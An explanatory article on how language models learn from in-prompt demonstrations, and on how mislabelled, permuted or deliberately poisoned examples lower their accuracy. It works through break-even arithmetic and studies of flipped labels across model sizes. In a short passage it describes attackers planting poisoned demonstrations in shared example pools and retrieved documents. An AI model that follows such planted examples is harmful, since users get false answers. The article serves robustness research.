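# In-context learning with good and poisoned examples: the trade-off between accuracy gains and robustness

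## What is the trade-off between learning from good examples and resisting bad ones?

In-context learning is when a language model adapts to a task using material in its prompt, with no change to its weights (the numbers set by training). This material is usually a handful of demonstrations, which are example inputs paired with their answers. To sort film reviews by sentiment, for example, a user can paste in a few labelled reviews followed by an unlabelled one, and the model supplies the missing label. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) compared three settings on OpenAI's GPT-3: zero-shot, with an instruction and no demonstrations; one-shot, with one demonstration; and few-shot, typically with 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot.

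Demonstrations can also be wrong. If the pasted reviews have false labels, the same model may copy the error onto the new review and score lower than it would with no demonstrations. Ignoring all examples would avoid this loss but also give up the improvement from good ones. Whether a system does better by relying on every example or ignoring them all depends on how large the improvement and the loss are, and how often bad examples turn up.

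### One prompt, three ways

The reviews below are invented. The layout follows the prompts that Krishna Kumar (2025) used to compare eight small open models in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*.

| | No examples | Correct examples | Permuted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Label the review POS or NEG. | Label the review POS or NEG. | Label the review POS or NEG. |
| Example 1 | none | "Two hours I want back." NEG | "Two hours I want back." POS |
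| Example 2 | none | "I grinned all the way home." POS | "I grinned all the way home." NEG |
| Question | "A warm, funny film." | "A warm, funny film." | "A warm, funny film." |
| Right answer | POS | POS | POS |

The last column covers permuted labels, a test condition in which every class name is consistently replaced with another. With two classes the names are swapped, and with three they rotate. In Krishna Kumar's tasks on whether one sentence follows from another, "entailment" became "neutral", "neutral" became "contradiction" and "contradiction" became "entailment".

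Nothing in the prompt marks the last column as a mistake. A user might want labels with reversed meanings, in which case copying the pattern would be correct. Researchers who study corrupted demonstrations treat the true label as correct by convention, so they score a model that follows the swap as wrong.

A model's zero-shot baseline is its accuracy over many questions when the prompt contains no examples. Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, treat this baseline as the safe level of performance because it doesn't depend on anything a user pasted in and because developers test models extensively without examples before release. Their system returns the zero-shot answer when the model's confidence with the examples stays too low. However, *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context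 Learning* (2026) uses rule-finding tasks on which models score near chance without examples, so the zero-shot answer on those tasks is little better than guessing.

### Layers, heads and confidence

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a long list of numbers for each one. Its layers update these numbers one after another. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) follows the view that each layer adds to the numbers, and that a fixed matrix and a normalising step then turn the final numbers into a probability for every possible next token.

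The attention heads in a layer work in parallel. Each head computes a query from the current token and uses it to fetch information from earlier tokens that match, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes. The rest of the layer processes each token separately, so a demonstration earlier in the prompt can affect the answer only through attention.

Wynn and colleagues define confidence as the highest probability the model gives to any of the allowed labels. If POS gets 0.8 and NEG gets 0.2, the answer is POS and the confidence is 0.8, even if POS is wrong. Applying the final matrix to the representation after each earlier layer also gives an answer and a confidence for that layer.

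### Where bad examples come from

A corrupted demonstration is one with a wrong or misleading input or answer, whatever the cause. The most common cause is an honest labelling error. Annotators disagree about whether a tweet is hateful, the categories are vague, and some wrong labels end up in the data set. In *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, Kang, Son and colleagues (2024) studied systems that use such a data set as a shared pool and retrieve the most relevant examples for each new question. A mislabelled example in the pool can then end up in the prompt of anyone who asks a similar question. They flipped a set share of the pool's labels at random and put ten retrieved demonstrations in each prompt. On hate-speech tweets, with a retriever that returned a fairly balanced mix of classes, the small open model Mistral-7B scored 74.6% with no labels flipped, 67.5% with a fifth flipped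 and 57.5% with half flipped.

Users make the same mistakes when writing examples by hand. Wynn and colleagues imagine a busy nurse who prepares demonstrations for a clinical model and marks a non-urgent case as urgent. They also mention users who specify the wrong task, so that each answer might be fine for some other purpose.

Irrelevant examples seem to do only mild harm. They get into prompts mostly through retrieval, when the closest match in the pool isn't very similar to the query. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, took prompts with 32 labelled film reviews and replaced some of the reviews with neutral facts, such as that the sun rises in the east. Accuracy fell only mildly, and hardly at all for the newer Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 models.

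In the same experiments, one kind of correctly labeled demonstration reduced accuracy much more. Qiu and colleagues edited reviews to flip their sentiment ("I can say" became "I can't say") and updated the labels to match. With all 32 demonstrations edited, Llama-2-7B's accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 96.4% to 56.9%, while the accuracy of the largest Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 models barely changed. They attribute the drop to the prompt making reversal so prominent that the model applies it to reviews with nothing to reverse. Whether or not that explanation is right, checking the labels would not have caught any of the edited examples.

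Permuted labels are harder to produce by accident, though reversing the answer key in a spreadsheet would produce them. They are mainly used as a stress test. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) compared them with random labels and with prompts in which half the labels were right. After 40 demonstrations, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, was 28 points less accurate with permuted labels than with correct ones. The gap was 15 points for random labels and 12 for half-correct ones. On tasks with more than two classes, GPT-J increasingly picked the wrong label that the permutation dictated, doing so twice as often after 40 demonstrations as at the start, whereas a confused model would have spread its errors across the wrong labels.

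A poisoned demonstration is a corrupted one that someone planted on purpose. It can take any of the forms above, and the attacker can choose the most harmful one. Someone who poisons their own prompt mostly spoils their own answers, so the risk lies mainly in shared pools of demonstrations that outsiders can add to and in documents that a system retrieves automatically.

### Gain, damage and the break-even share

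Let $A_0$ be the zero-shot accuracy, $A_+$ the accuracy with correct demonstrations and $A_-$ the accuracy with corrupted ones. Then

$$G = A_+ - A_0 \quad \text{(the gain)}, \qquad D = A_0 - A_- \quad \text{(the damage)}.$$

Suppose a share $q$ of the prompts contains corrupted demonstrations, and the system has to follow one rule for every prompt: use the demonstrations, or ignore them. If it uses them, its accuracy is

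$$(1-q)(A_0 + G) + q(A_0 - D) = A_0 + (1-q)G - qD.$$

If it ignores them, its accuracy is $A_0$. The two are equal when $(1-q)G = qD$, which gives the break-even share

$$q^* = \frac{G}{G+D}.$$

The system should use the examples only below $q^*$. In a hypothetical case, accuracy is 70% zero-shot, 85% with correct demonstrations and 45% with corrupted ones. The gain from correct demonstrations is then $G = 15$ points, the loss from corrupted ones is $D = 25$ points, and $q^* = 15/40 = 37.5\%$.

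Medicine has used the same arithmetic for decades. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* credits it to a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer on how probable a disease must be before treatment is worth its harms. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, write the threshold as $1/(1 + B/H)$, where $B$ is the benefit of treatment and $H$ its harm. If the benefit is nine times the harm, treatment is worth giving once the probability of disease passes 10%. Replacing $B$ with $G$ and $H$ with $D$ gives the probability of a good prompt above which the examples are worth using. For the invented numbers that is 62.5%, the same break-even point as a 37.5% probability of a bad prompt.

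One rule for every prompt is a crude policy. A perfect selector would know which prompts were corrupted, ignore the demonstrations in those and use the rest, for an accuracy of $A_0 + (1-q)G$. With the same invented numbers:

| Corrupted share q | Always use examples | Never use examples | Perfect selector | Selector's lead over the better fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.0 | 70.0 | 85.0 | 0.0 |
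| 10% | 81.0 | 70.0 | 83.5 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 77.0 | 70.0 | 82.0 | 5.0 |
| 37.5% | 70.0 | 70.0 | 79.4 | 9.4 |
| 50% | 65.0 | 70.0 | 77.5 | 7.5 |
| 75% | 55.0 | 70.0 | 73.8 | 3.8 |
| 100% | 45.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 0.0 |

The last column shows the maximum gain from telling good prompts from bad. This gain peaks at the break-even share, where it equals $GD/(G+D)$, and falls to zero when the prompts are all good or all bad. If one prompt in a hundred is corrupted, perfect detection would add a quarter of a point.

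Krishna Kumar's experiments provide real values for all three columns of the example prompt. The table uses his results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, with eight demonstrations per prompt. The last three columns are calculated from his figures.

| Task | Zero-shot | Correct | Permuted | G | D | q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 90.4 | 92.5 | 47.4 | 2.1 | 43.0 | 5% |
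| News topics (AG News) | 76.0 | 85.6 | 43.9 | 9.6 | 32.1 | 23% |
| Sentence inference (MNLI) | 60.9 | 77.6 | 58.9 | 16.7 | 2.0 | 89% |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 69.2 | 64.6 | 44.7 | −4.6 | 24.5 | never use |
| Paraphrase (QQP) | 40.6 | 78.4 | 71.6 | 37.8 | −31.0 | always use |
| Average of all eight tasks | 69.5 | 79.3 | 52.8 | 9.8 | 16.7 | 37% |

The average is close to the invented example, but individual tasks differ widely from it. On film reviews, the benefit disappears when one prompt in twenty is corrupted, while on MNLI it lasts until nearly nine in ten are. The formula doesn't apply to the two paraphrase tasks. On MRPC, even correct demonstrations lowered accuracy. On QQP, zero-shot accuracy was below chance, and even demonstrations with swapped labels raised it by 31 points, presumably because they conveyed something about the task besides the labels.

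These figures exclude replies that matched no label, which made up 12.9% of the zero-shot answers on AG News. If demonstrations made most of those replies match a label, the true gain on AG News is larger than 9.6.

The trade-off varies between tasks partly because zero-shot accuracy limits how much examples can help or hurt. A model that scores 90% without examples can gain at most 10 points from good ones and lose up to 90 from poisoned ones. So a model with higher zero-shot accuracy should tolerate a smaller share of corrupted prompts, unless it is also harder to mislead.

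This analysis makes two simplifications. First, it uses the net gain, which hides the answers that good examples make worse. On SST-2, Krishna Kumar's numbers imply that correct demonstrations corrected about 6% of the answers and made about 4% wrong. A selector that judged each question separately could therefore beat the "perfect" one in the table above, which judges only whether the prompt is good. Second, it treats prompts as either good or bad, when many are mixed. If a tenth of a pool's labels are wrong and errors are independent, about 65% of prompts with ten demonstrations contain at least one error, yet Mistral-7B lost only about 3 points at that noise rate in the tweet experiment of Kang and colleagues. $D$ depends on how many of the examples are wrong and in what way, so each break-even share applies to only one kind of corruption.

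### Two ways to lose

No real selector is perfect, and it can fail by discarding useful examples or by following false ones. Each good prompt that it discards costs $G$ on average; each corrupted prompt that it lets through costs $D$. If it discards a share $\alpha$ of the good prompts and lets through a share $\beta$ of the corrupted ones, and its mistakes fall on typical prompts, it ends up below the perfect selector by

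$$(1-q)\,\alpha\, G + q\,\beta\, D.$$

Suppose, with the same invented numbers, that the selector wrongly discards 10% of good examples and lets through 10% of false ones. When a fifth of the prompts are corrupted, the first error lowers accuracy by 1.2 points and the second by 0.5. Accuracy is then 80.3%, compared with 77% when every example is used. When only 2% of the prompts are corrupted, accuracy is about 83.2% with the same selector and 84.2% without one. The selector now causes more errors than it prevents, even though it catches nine in ten bad prompts, because nearly everything it discards is good.

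## How much do correct examples still improve current models?

A system that ignores every example loses the gain, $G$, on each prompt whose examples were good. In 2020 that loss was about 7 points for GPT-3 on TriviaQA. It also looked likely to grow, because the GPT-3 paper found that few-shot accuracy rose faster with model size than zero-shot accuracy did (quoted in *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness*, 2026). Since then the gain has become much less uniform. Even on a single set of logic puzzles, it ranges from almost 20 points to slightly below zero for open models released in 2026.

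### School mathematics

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested whether worked examples, which show the reasoning as well as the answer, still help models with mathematics. They used the full test sets of GSM8K (1,319 grade-school word problems) and MATH (5,000 high-school competition problems). They tested open models of up to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Llama-3 and Gemma-2 families, plus Ministral-8B. In every prompt, with or without examples, they told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box.

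On GSM8K, a scoring error made the examples look more helpful than they were. The standard scoring software took the last number in a reply as the answer, but without examples, models often boxed the right number and then mentioned another. In one reply, the model boxed the correct answer, 6, but the software recorded 12. The examples ended with "So the answer is" and a number, and when models copied this ending, the software read their answers correctly. When Cheng and colleagues replaced the questions and reasoning in the examples with "xxx" but kept the closing phrase, part of the benefit remained. Accuracy fell back to the zero-shot level when they replaced that phrase too.

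They then changed the software to read the box and reran the comparison with eight examples per prompt, chosen by seven different methods. In most cases, prompts with examples scored no higher than the zero-shot prompt, and often scored lower. With other numbers of examples, the best results on GSM8K were around 0.2 points above zero-shot, or about three problems. On MATH, nearly every prompt with examples scored below zero-shot.

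Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, and the older Llama-2-7B and Qwen-7B were exceptions, and all improved significantly with examples. Better examples also helped somewhat. Cheng and colleagues had two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max, write the worked solutions, and these generally worked better than the eight ordinary examples. With six solutions from Qwen2.5-Max, Qwen2.5-72B did better on MATH than zero-shot.

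Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models mostly ignore the examples. Their best evidence is that replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" barely changed accuracy, especially for the 72-billion-parameter model. But "ignore" may be too strong. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B got 91 problems wrong both with and without eight examples, 92 wrong only without them and 91 wrong only with them. The examples changed the result on 183 problems, or 14% of the test, for a net gain of one. Any change to the prompt might have shifted as many borderline answers, so this doesn't show that the model learned from the examples' content. Even though the net gain was only one problem, a system that always picked the better of the two answers would have gained 7 points.

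### Logic puzzles and hidden maps

The same kind of example improves accuracy much more on other tasks. Qiu and colleagues tested twelve models on ProverQA, a set of puzzles in which the model must decide from given facts and rules whether a statement is true, false or uncertain. The few-shot prompts contained eight worked examples. The table shows accuracy in per cent for six of the models, with gains calculated from the paper's results.

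| Model | Medium: zero-shot | Medium: 8 examples | Gain | Hard: zero-shot | Hard: 8 examples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 83.0 | 88.3 | 5.3 | 56.5 | 74.5 | 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 82.0 | 86.8 | 4.8 | 59.3 | 75.2 | 15.9 |
| Gemma-4-4B | 65.5 | 85.2 | 19.7 | 61.5 | 70.2 | 8.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 90.2 | 91.5 | 1.3 | 87.3 | 85.9 | −1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 83.8 | 86.9 | 3.1 | 73.3 | 71.5 | −1.8 |
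| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.0 | 92.1 | 3.1 | 82.0 | 87.1 | 5.1 |

Ordinary worked examples did not help Qwen2.5-72B on the school mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, but they added 15.9 points on the hard ProverQA puzzles. Since the model is the same, the difference must come from the task or the way the model was tested. ProverQA appeared in 2025, after the model's release, while GSM8K and MATH date from 2021 and resemble a lot of training material.

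The newer models gained less on the hard puzzles. The average gain there was about 13 points for the six Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 models and about 2 points for the six Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 models. On the medium puzzles, the averages were much closer, at about 9 and 8 points. The newer group also contains smaller models, so this is only a rough comparison between generations.

Some of the gain may again come from format. The scoring script searched for the answer in a fixed layout and, if it found none, took the first letter in the reply that looked like an option. The examples showed this layout. The instructions also specified it, which should have limited the effect, but Qiu and colleagues don't measure how much of the gain comes from format.

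*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that is unlikely to have appeared in a model's training data. In the basic version, 16 fruit names are placed on a hidden four-by-four grid. The prompt lists 48 to 80 fruits visited on a random walk between neighbouring squares. It then gives six pairs of fruits in which the second lies two steps to the right of the first, and the model must name the partner of a new fruit. Each demonstration is another complete puzzle with its answer. The fruits are rearranged each time, so the model can't copy an earlier answer.

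Matsutani and colleagues compared prompts with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 demonstrations on grids of five shapes. Accuracy rose with more demonstrations for all three sizes of Qwen3 that they tested, then gradually levelled off. Demonstrations helped even when they came from grids of a different shape. However, their "zero-shot" prompt already includes three to ten pairs of fruits, depending on the grid, so it isn't a zero-shot baseline in the usual sense. Only the pairs show which direction counts as right, so the puzzle would have no definite answer without them.

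A model can also improve its score by elimination. On the four-by-four grid, the six pairs and the new fruit use 13 of the 16 names, and the answer is never one of those. A model that notices this can guess among the remaining three and be right a third of the time. Matsutani and colleagues tested how much this mattered by shuffling the walk in the final puzzle, which destroys the map but still allows elimination. The Qwen3 models scored nearly as well as before, so elimination probably accounts for much of their gain.

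Three closed models from 2026, GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus, did much worse when the walk was shuffled, which suggests that they were using the map. All three benefited substantially from demonstrations, and GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% with 32 of them. But to get immediate answers, the experimenters turned reasoning off, or to "low" for Gemini, and capped replies at 16 tokens. A model that can reason at length might solve the puzzle without demonstrations, in which case they would improve its accuracy less. I found no comparison of zero-shot and few-shot accuracy for a leading closed model from 2026 with its full reasoning switched on.

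### Why the gain depends on the task

A demonstration can show a model the task, the allowed answers and their format. If training and the instruction already provide this information, the demonstration adds little. This would explain why worked examples help little on GSM8K but a lot on unfamiliar puzzles, and why they still help older and weaker models with mathematics.

This also fits a result from Matsutani and colleagues, who trained a simple classifier to recover the hidden grid from a model's internal activations. The classifier worked about equally well with no demonstrations and with 32, so the model had inferred much of the grid from the walk alone. Demonstrations seem to have helped it use the grid to answer the question.

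More examples should matter less once the task is clear. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, tested five small open models on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A few representative examples worked as well as or better than a larger number, although results varied by model and data set.

Familiar data sets are a poor place to measure the gain from examples. In the tests by Qiu and colleagues, all six Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 models scored between 99.1% and 100% on film reviews with no examples, so adding examples could have raised a score by at most 0.9 points. The reviews may be easy, or the models may have seen them in training, since the data set has been public for years. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations. Either way, a gain of zero on these reviews is weak evidence of how much examples would help with a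 company's own categories, which no model has seen.

Experimenters can get around this by replacing the class names with arbitrary words. Suppose the labels are "river" for positive reviews and "stone" for negative ones, and the instruction doesn't explain them. Without examples, a model can't tell which is which, so it should score about 50% however well it remembers the data set. If it scores higher when given examples, the gain comes from the examples. Wynn and colleagues use such names in their risk-control experiments for this reason.

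Renaming the labels, however, creates much of the gain that it measures. A model that could label every review correctly under the usual names now needs the examples to reach the same score, so its gain rises from almost nothing to as much as 50 points. Renaming is a good test of whether a model can learn from a prompt, but it greatly overstates how much accuracy a cautious system would give up on ordinary film reviews, where the label names already make the task clear.

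### Correct examples that lower accuracy

Correct examples can lower accuracy by far more than the one or two points seen so far. In the film-review experiment of Qiu and colleagues, Llama-2-7B scored 96.4% with no examples, 100% with 32 ordinary reviews, and 56.9% with the 32 edited reviews, whose sentiment had been reversed. (The paper's main text gives 96.4% as the score with ordinary reviews, but its full results show that this is the zero-shot score.) Ordinary reviews therefore raised accuracy by 3.6 points and edited ones lowered it by 39.5, so the model does better without examples once about 8% of prompts contain edited reviews.

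On the logic puzzles, Qiu and colleagues made subtler changes. They added irrelevant facts to the examples, such as a second person who is also a famous musician, and shuffled the order of the statements, without changing the reasoning or the answer. With all eight examples altered, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 57.8% to 51.9% on the hard puzzles, just below its zero-shot score of 53.0%. Qwen2.5-14B fell from 74.5% to 67.6%, which was still 11 points above its zero-shot score. For most models, the changes reduced the gain from examples but did not eliminate it. All twelve models did better with altered examples than with none on the medium puzzles, and nine of the twelve did on the hard ones.

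The effect was larger in arithmetic, at least for one model. The researchers added irrelevant quantities to the example problems, such as the weight of some marbles when the question was how many there were. With 16 altered examples, Llama-2-7B's accuracy on the more complex problems dropped from 50.5% to 28.2%, while the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions didn't get worse on those problems. Qiu and colleagues report no zero-shot scores for this test, so it isn't clear whether the smallest model would have done better with no examples.

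In a control experiment, the test questions were edited as well, so the models had to judge reviews with reversed sentiment, many of them negated sentences. The table gives the models' accuracy on those reviews in per cent.

| Model | No examples | 32 ordinary examples | 32 edited examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 79.1 | 37.3 | 99.2 |
| Gemma-4-4B | 72.7 | 41.4 | 84.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.3 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
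| Qwen3.5-2B | 58.2 | 39.2 | 15.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.5 | 46.1 | 93.9 |

This time, the ordinary reviews, which were unaltered and correctly labeled, cut the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B, a 2026 model, by 38 points. With two classes, a score below 50% is worse than random guessing. The ordinary examples probably led the model to rely on words like "wonderful" and overlook the "can't" before them. The edited examples, which badly hurt Llama-2-7B's accuracy on ordinary reviews, raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy here by 9 points.

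The test set is small, about 110 reviews judging by the zero-shot scores, but that can't explain differences this large. Examples that resemble the question aren't enough either. Qwen3.5-2B did even worse with edited examples than with ordinary ones, and so did the smallest Gemma-4 model. Gemma-4-31B did well with both kinds.

When Dikaios and colleagues gave models a single correct example, the example's class significantly affected accuracy for most models. An example of "entailment" (where the second sentence follows from the first) worked best.

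Whether a correctly labelled example helps depends on the question, the model and the other examples in the prompt. The same 32 ordinary reviews raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 96.4% to 100% on ordinary questions but lowered it from 93.6% to 48.0% on edited ones. A system would therefore sometimes do better to ignore its examples, even if all of them are correctly labelled.

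## Why do models that learn more from examples also follow false ones?

A film distributor screens reviews for complaints, writing POS when it finds one and NEG when it doesn't, as a laboratory would for a medical test. A film magazine sorts the same reviews by sentiment, with POS for praise, but someone has swapped the labels in its examples. Both send a model the same eight labelled reviews, followed by "A warm, funny film." The correct answer is NEG for the distributor and POS for the magazine.

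No model can serve both from the examples alone. The argument has three premises:

1. The complaints desk and the magazine send identical prompts.
2. Apart from random sampling, a model's answer depends only on its weights and its prompt, so both senders have the same chance of getting each answer.
3. The right answer for the complaints desk is the wrong answer for the magazine.

If the model follows the swapped labels with probability $p$, it is right with probability $p$ for the complaints desk and $1-p$ for the magazine. These probabilities add up to 1 for any model, whatever its size or training. A model that always adopts the rule in its examples ($p=1$) is always right for the complaints desk but repeats every false label for the magazine, while one that never adopts it ($p=0$) is always right for the magazine but can't learn the complaints desk's code.

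Suppose that a share $s$ of the people who send such prompts mean the swap. The model's accuracy over all of them is

$$sp + (1-s)(1-p).$$

This is highest at $p=1$ if $s$ is above one half and at $p=0$ if $s$ is below one half. If 30% of senders mean the swap, the best policy is to always ignore the swap, which gives the wrong answer 30% of the time.

The argument applies only when the examples contradict what the model would otherwise assume. Few people want film reviews with reversed labels, so a model that always ignored such reversals would lose little useful ability. But a company that sorts its mail into "queue 3" and "queue 7" uses labels with no ordinary meaning. Examples with the two labels swapped look just as plausible, and the model can learn the company's scheme only by following the examples.

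### What can break the tie

An instruction can make clear what the labels mean. The complaints desk only needs to write "POS means that the review contains a complaint", and the magazine only needs to write "use POS and NEG in their ordinary sense". This doesn't help if the person who planted the examples can also edit the instruction.

Prior knowledge helps when one explanation for the labels is much more common than the other. Suppose that one label in ten is wrong by accident, independently of the rest, and that one sender in 100,000 reverses the labels on purpose. The chance of four accidental errors in four examples is 1 in 10,000. That is ten times the chance of a deliberate reversal, so the model should keep the ordinary meaning. The chance of eight errors in eight examples is 1 in 100 million. A deliberate reversal is then a thousand times more likely, so the model should follow the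 labels. However, this calculation rules out only independent mistakes. A reversed answer key or an attacker can flip all eight labels at once, just as a sender with a legitimate reason to reverse them would.

Actual models also seem to weigh the number of examples against prior knowledge. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a language model needed substantially more examples to adopt reversed sentiment labels on financial text than to take on a persona. A mathematical model of this process predicted the probability of a reversed answer with a correlation of 0.96 on held-out data.

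The source of the examples is a third clue. Labels the user typed deserve more weight than labels from a pool that strangers can edit, but the model has to know the source and act on it. In the *IHEval* benchmark (2025), a lower-priority instruction conflicts with a higher-priority one, and most errors came from models treating the lower-priority instruction as the main task. When one instruction asked for a Spanish translation and another for the verbs in a message, Claude 3 Sonnet gave the verbs in Spanish. Demonstrations only imply a rule, so models may find their priority even harder to work out.

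### Random labels and identical labels

An early result suggested that models hardly use the labels in their examples. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues found that accuracy barely fell when they gave the examples random labels. Liu reports the same result for small models in *In-Context Fixation* (2026).

With two classes, about half of random labels are right by chance, and the wrong ones follow no pattern that a model could learn in place of the true rule. The examples still show which labels are allowed and what an answer looks like. So we can't use the random-label result to predict what a model will do when every label follows the same false rule.

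Random labels also sometimes hurt accuracy, as they did for GPT-J and Mistral-7B. Liu cites Yoo et al. (2022) and Kossen et al. (2024) as evidence that the link between inputs and labels matters under some conditions.

Liu's own experiments show that accuracy falls sharply when all the demonstrations have the same label. Liu gave six base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions, eight demonstrations with one label, such as "cat", before a question whose answer was "dog". Every model scored 12% or less. Qwen3-8B scored 86% with a balanced mix of labels, 42% with seven "cat" labels and one "dog", and 0% with eight "cat" labels. The other five models scored only 51% to 70% with balanced labels, so their drops are harder to interpret.

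A prompt can end up like this even when every label is correct. For example, a retriever that looks for close matches may return eight examples from the same class.

Liu also replaced the labels with five nonsense words. The models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu concludes that models treat the labels in the examples as a complete list of allowed answers. That is reasonable when no example uses the word "dog", so this test measures how closely models follow examples more than how often they make mistakes.

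Liu reports a stronger effect in larger models, but the evidence is weak. Qwen3-8B's score fell the most on the cat-and-dog task mainly because it started highest. Within the Llama family, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 12% and the 1-billion-parameter model scored 0%.

### Larger models and flipped labels

*Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Wei et al., 2023) tested consistently false labels on six tasks with two classes each. Each prompt contained 16 examples per class, and the share of flipped labels increased from none to all. The paper scored answers against the true labels, so a model that scored 90% with no labels flipped would score 10% if it perfectly followed labels that were all flipped.

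Flipping the labels in the examples barely changed the accuracy of small models. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, however, fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with every label flipped, and that of Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%. These scores are far below the 50% expected from random guessing, so the larger models must have learned the false rule from the examples and applied it.

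The same research shows why this ability is useful. When Wei and colleagues replaced the usual labels with "foo" and "bar", accuracy fell a lot in small models but only a little in large ones. In judging whether one sentence follows from another, the 8- and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM scored near chance, while the 540-billion-parameter version scored well above it. The largest model could learn unfamiliar labels, as the complaints desk needs, but it could also learn false ones.

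Size is only part of the explanation. The largest GPT-3 model, with about 175 billion parameters, fell only to chance accuracy when every label was false. Wei and colleagues count it as a "small" model because it behaves like one, which makes their claim about size partly circular. The three versions of PaLM allow a cleaner comparison because they differ only in size.

Training can also weaken the link between learning new labels and following false ones. Flan-PaLM is PaLM with further training on tasks phrased as instructions. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, the smallest Flan-PaLM scored 9.6 points higher than the smallest PaLM. Yet no Flan-PaLM model fell below chance when every label was flipped. The extra training improved the models' ability to learn new labels and also strengthened their reliance on the ordinary meaning of familiar ones. That reliance protects against false labels,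 but it also makes it harder for users to redefine familiar labels on purpose.

### A theory of sensitivity to noise

*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) offers a mathematical explanation for the effect of size, based on a simple model with one attention layer. The model takes $M$ examples, each a list of numbers $x$ with an answer $y$, and predicts the answer for a new $x$. The true answer is a weighted sum of the numbers in $x$, and each example's answer contains random noise with variance $\sigma^2$.

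The size of the model is the rank $r$ of its attention matrix, or the number of independent directions in the input that it can use. Shi and colleagues prove that the best model of rank $r$ keeps the $r$ directions along which inputs vary most and discards the rest. Let $S$ be the variance in the true answer that comes from the directions it keeps, and $R$ the variance from those it discards. If the training prompts were long, its average squared error is about

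$$R + \frac{1}{M}\Big[(r+1)S + rR + r\sigma^2\Big].$$

A larger model misses less of the signal, so $R$ shrinks. But it also picks up noise from more directions, and the term $r\sigma^2/M$ grows. If a small model of rank $r$ already captures everything that matters, a larger one of rank $r'$ only adds error, by about

$$\frac{r'-r}{M}\,(S+\sigma^2).$$

With 16 examples, eight unnecessary directions and $S=1$, the larger model's extra error is 0.5 when the labels are clean and 1.0 when they have noise with a variance of 1.

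A second version of the theory uses a two-layer model and measures size by the number of attention heads. The correct answer depends on whether two hidden features match. If four of 1,024 features are important, the best small model needs 6 heads to cover those four, and the best large model uses 22 to cover all 1,024. Both capture the useful signal, but under the formula of Shi and colleagues, the small model has only 3/11 as much noise energy.

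These results rest on strong assumptions. Both models are far simpler than a language model, and both have reached the best possible solution in training. The comparisons that favour small models also assume that a small model covers every feature the task needs. When it doesn't, a larger model may do better despite the extra noise.

The theory also fits scattered errors better than a consistent swap. Shi and colleagues treat a rising share of flipped labels as rising noise, but when every label is flipped, the examples follow a clear rule. In the one-layer model, reversing every $y$ reverses the prediction at any rank, because no answer is more likely than another before the model processes the examples. Small and large versions would therefore follow the false rule equally. The theory can't explain why small language models in the 2023 experiments kept the ordinary meaning of "positive"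 and large ones did not.

Shi and colleagues repeated those experiments on Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, using 16 examples per prompt. The larger models again lost more accuracy as the share of flipped labels rose, both with and without chat training. In a separate test, they inserted an irrelevant sentence next to a film review. Llama-2-13B attended mostly to the review, while Llama-2-70B attended to both, as the theory predicts.

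### Repeats on newer models

In 2025, Krishna Kumar returned to small models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and concluded that they cannot flip their labels. One of the main arguments is that their "semantic override rate" was exactly zero. But the rate counts an answer only if it matches both the true label and the swapped label. Swapping changes every label, so no answer can match both, and any model would score zero.

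The share of answers that matched the swapped label is better evidence. Krishna Kumar reports 52.6% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on film reviews with eight examples, about what random guessing would give. On news topics, which have four classes, 43.9% of its answers were right and 20.8% matched the swapped label. The other two labels made up the remaining 35.3%, an average of about 18% each. On both tasks, the false examples seem to have confused the model more than they taught it a new rule.

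Confusion still reduced accuracy a lot. On the two film-review tasks, a single false example lowered it by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered it by more than 40. More examples might have pushed the model below chance, since Wei and colleagues used 32 on their two-class tasks.

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with just over a billion parameters can learn flipped labels. Some of these models, such as Mamba2, replace attention with a running summary of the text. When the flipped label counted as the right answer, every model improved with examples on tasks that involve understanding a given text, and models built on attention improved most.

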